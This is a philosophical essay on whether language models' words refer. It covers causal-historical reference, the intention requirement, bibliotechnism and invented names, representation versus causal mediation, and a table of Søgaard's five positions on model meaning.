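Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The trail means nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and its description fits Gödel instead. His word "Peano" must therefore get its reference from something other than his knowledge or experience.

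Mandelkern and Linzen take a historical explanation of reference from Putnam and Saul Kripke. People used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and this chain of uses leads to Luke. A language model trained on the same sentence may be at the end of the same chain. Bender and Koller's octopus received only form, but on this view the form came with a history. That history can fix what a word refers to even if the system using the word knows nothing about it and has no internal state that resembles the referent.

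Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They are unconvinced by the usual arguments that it doesn't, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write competently. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who presumably means something by what he writes, and sceptics deny that a language model does.

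Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that causal history is too easy to acquire. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good chatbot, yet nobody would say that it understands language. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that referring is not the same as understanding, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding very little about him. That answer is fair, but it means that inherited reference can't explain why one model answers questions about Warsaw better than another.

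### Whether a name needs an intention

Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model would need certain kinds of intentions for its outputs to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have them.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that it depends on which intention is required. If Luke had to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, his word would refer to Gödel. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the name as one's community does, which even a small child can have. They think it is an open question whether a language model can have this intention.

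In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words refer anyway. Millière and Buckner explain that he thinks a model's design can replace the speaker's intention. That intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and a system built to reproduce patterns in its training text does that too. Pepp goes further in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). On Millière and Buckner's reading, she uses involuntary reference and children's speech to argue that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on.

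Neither argument has settled the matter. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model uses belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can be true or false.

### Names that nobody has used before

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the page blew into a faulty copier. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the copy's meaning derivative because it depends on what the biographer wrote. They call the view that language models are also just a technology for passing on human text "bibliotechnism". On this view, everything the models write has at most derivative meaning.

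Models also write new sentences, though, and it is less obvious how these could inherit their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through simpler programs. Suppose a program copies words at random from human texts and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word keeps its meaning, but they judge the whole not to be a meaningful sentence, because only chance put the words in that order. A better program takes a human sentence and replaces the names in it. If it writes "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of a human sentence. Language models preserve a more general property of their training text, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility; a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. On this account, both the words' meanings and whatever joins them into a claim come from the training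 text, not from a picture inside the model.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if it is new, no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. A model can also draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

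The name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random word generator had happened to produce the same prompt, so the reference doesn't seem to depend on a person having written the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore turn to interpretationism, a theory on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. If the theory is right, the new names are evidence that models have intentions. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have a particular object in mind.

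Pepp's suggestion implies that inherited reference may need at least an inner connection for new names, even though it needs no inner picture for old ones. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the model has him in mind, something inside the model should connect the name with him, perhaps in the way that binding IDs connect Ann with Rome. Researchers could look for this connection, change it so that the name goes with Danton, and see whether the model's later answers about Marion Starlight fit Danton instead.

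### Causes without representations

John Krakauer and William Ramsey doubt that there is good enough evidence for many of the representations that neuroscientists describe. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise their argument, a "causal mediator" can explain the same findings. This is a state that passes on the influence of one thing to another and need not be about either. Krakauer and Ramsey want stricter evidence, such as evidence of how higher-level operations use the state.

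Their subject is the brain, but the same doubt applies to language models. We could report just that the name "Cairo" produces a certain vector and that changing the vector changes the model's answer. It is fair to ask what more we would explain by adding that the vector represents Cairo's latitude.

*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) responds to earlier criticism by Ramsey. When neuroscientists describe a cell as representing an edge, the description justifies focusing on the edge and ignoring everything that happens between the edge and the cell. For a language model, what lies in between includes surveyors, atlases and travel writers. Calling a vector in the model a representation of Cairo's latitude assumes that we may ignore all of them, which is the point in question.

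The Othello experiments provide a better reply. Because researchers knew that the network's internal state stood for a board, they could predict the results even for boards that no legal game can reach. With only a list of causes and effects, they could have recorded the results afterwards but not predicted them.

Ramsey might well accept this. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau 2011) reports that Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) counts the structured representations assumed by the computational theory of mind as representations, but regards many other supposed representations as closer to causal mediators. The objection is stronger against a single direction that a probe has found than against a set of states whose relations the system uses.

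### Conversation as make-believe

Ruyant holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, not the world. This view is based on the idea that norms of appropriate use determine what any map or model represents. For example, someone who uses a map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels is misusing it, and it remains a map of Lisbon whatever the user intends.

He gives several reasons for denying that a language model is a model of the world. Its tokens include fragments such as "und" and "ired" from "undesired", which stand for parts of words rather than parts of things. Its makers train it on texts and call it a model of language. They also remove insults and low-quality pages from the training text and later adjust the model to behave like a helpful assistant.

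On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a game of make-believe, in which the model helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go. Ruyant notes that Mallory reached the same conclusion by another route, holding that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning but are meaningful within the fiction. The text can come to make genuine claims if a person adopts it, as when someone signs and sends a letter that a chatbot drafted. An engineer's imagined bridge likewise becomes real when someone builds it.

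People ask chatbots factual questions and act on the answers, which Ruyant calls misuse. But he also accepts that established practice can set the norms of use. If companies offer chatbots as sources of information and people routinely use them that way, his theory gives a reason to think the norm has changed. He could answer that training on text makes a model unfit for this purpose, but whether it does depends on how reliable the model's answers are.

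### Where inner pictures still matter

Søgaard sorts the debate about meaning into five positions. The right-hand column below adds what each implies about inner pictures.

| What a language model has | Some defenders | Place of an inner picture |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Bender and Koller; Searle | Some defenders deny that text can produce one |
| Meaning from relations between expressions | Piantadosi and Hill | Inner structure matters but need not depict the world |
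| The same, plus reference through matching structure | Søgaard's earlier work | Essential |
| The same relations, plus reference through the history of words | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Unnecessary |
| The same relations, plus reference only after human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Unnecessary, though feedback must select suitable inner states |

Søgaard now defends a combined view, on which the history of use naturally fixes the reference of proper names and inner structure naturally fixes that of colour words. He rejects the view that only feedback can give a model's words reference. A model that was already perfect would go through feedback unchanged, so on that view two identical models would differ in meaning because of their histories alone, as with the Swamp LLM.

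Suppose a text-only model met all five picturing conditions for the cities of Europe. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that its word "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw for the same reason as before, and that the picture only helps explain why the model's answers are good. Piantadosi and Hill would count the picture as part of the model's concepts, but would also find meaning in a model whose concepts were related to each other as human concepts are, without forming a map. Arai and Tsugawa would presumably not change their view, because a picture commits nobody to anything until someone uses it to make a claim.

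Krakauer and Ramsey would ask which later operations use the map of Europe, and a good answer would give them the kind of evidence they want. Ruyant could accept that the model contains the map and still hold that the model as a whole represents appropriate texts, with the map as part of the machinery that produces them. The discovery would be hardest to reconcile with the view that a system trained on text can have only syntax. Bender and Koller could still maintain that such a model does not grasp what speakers intend to communicate, but it would be much harder to deny that something in it was about Warsaw.
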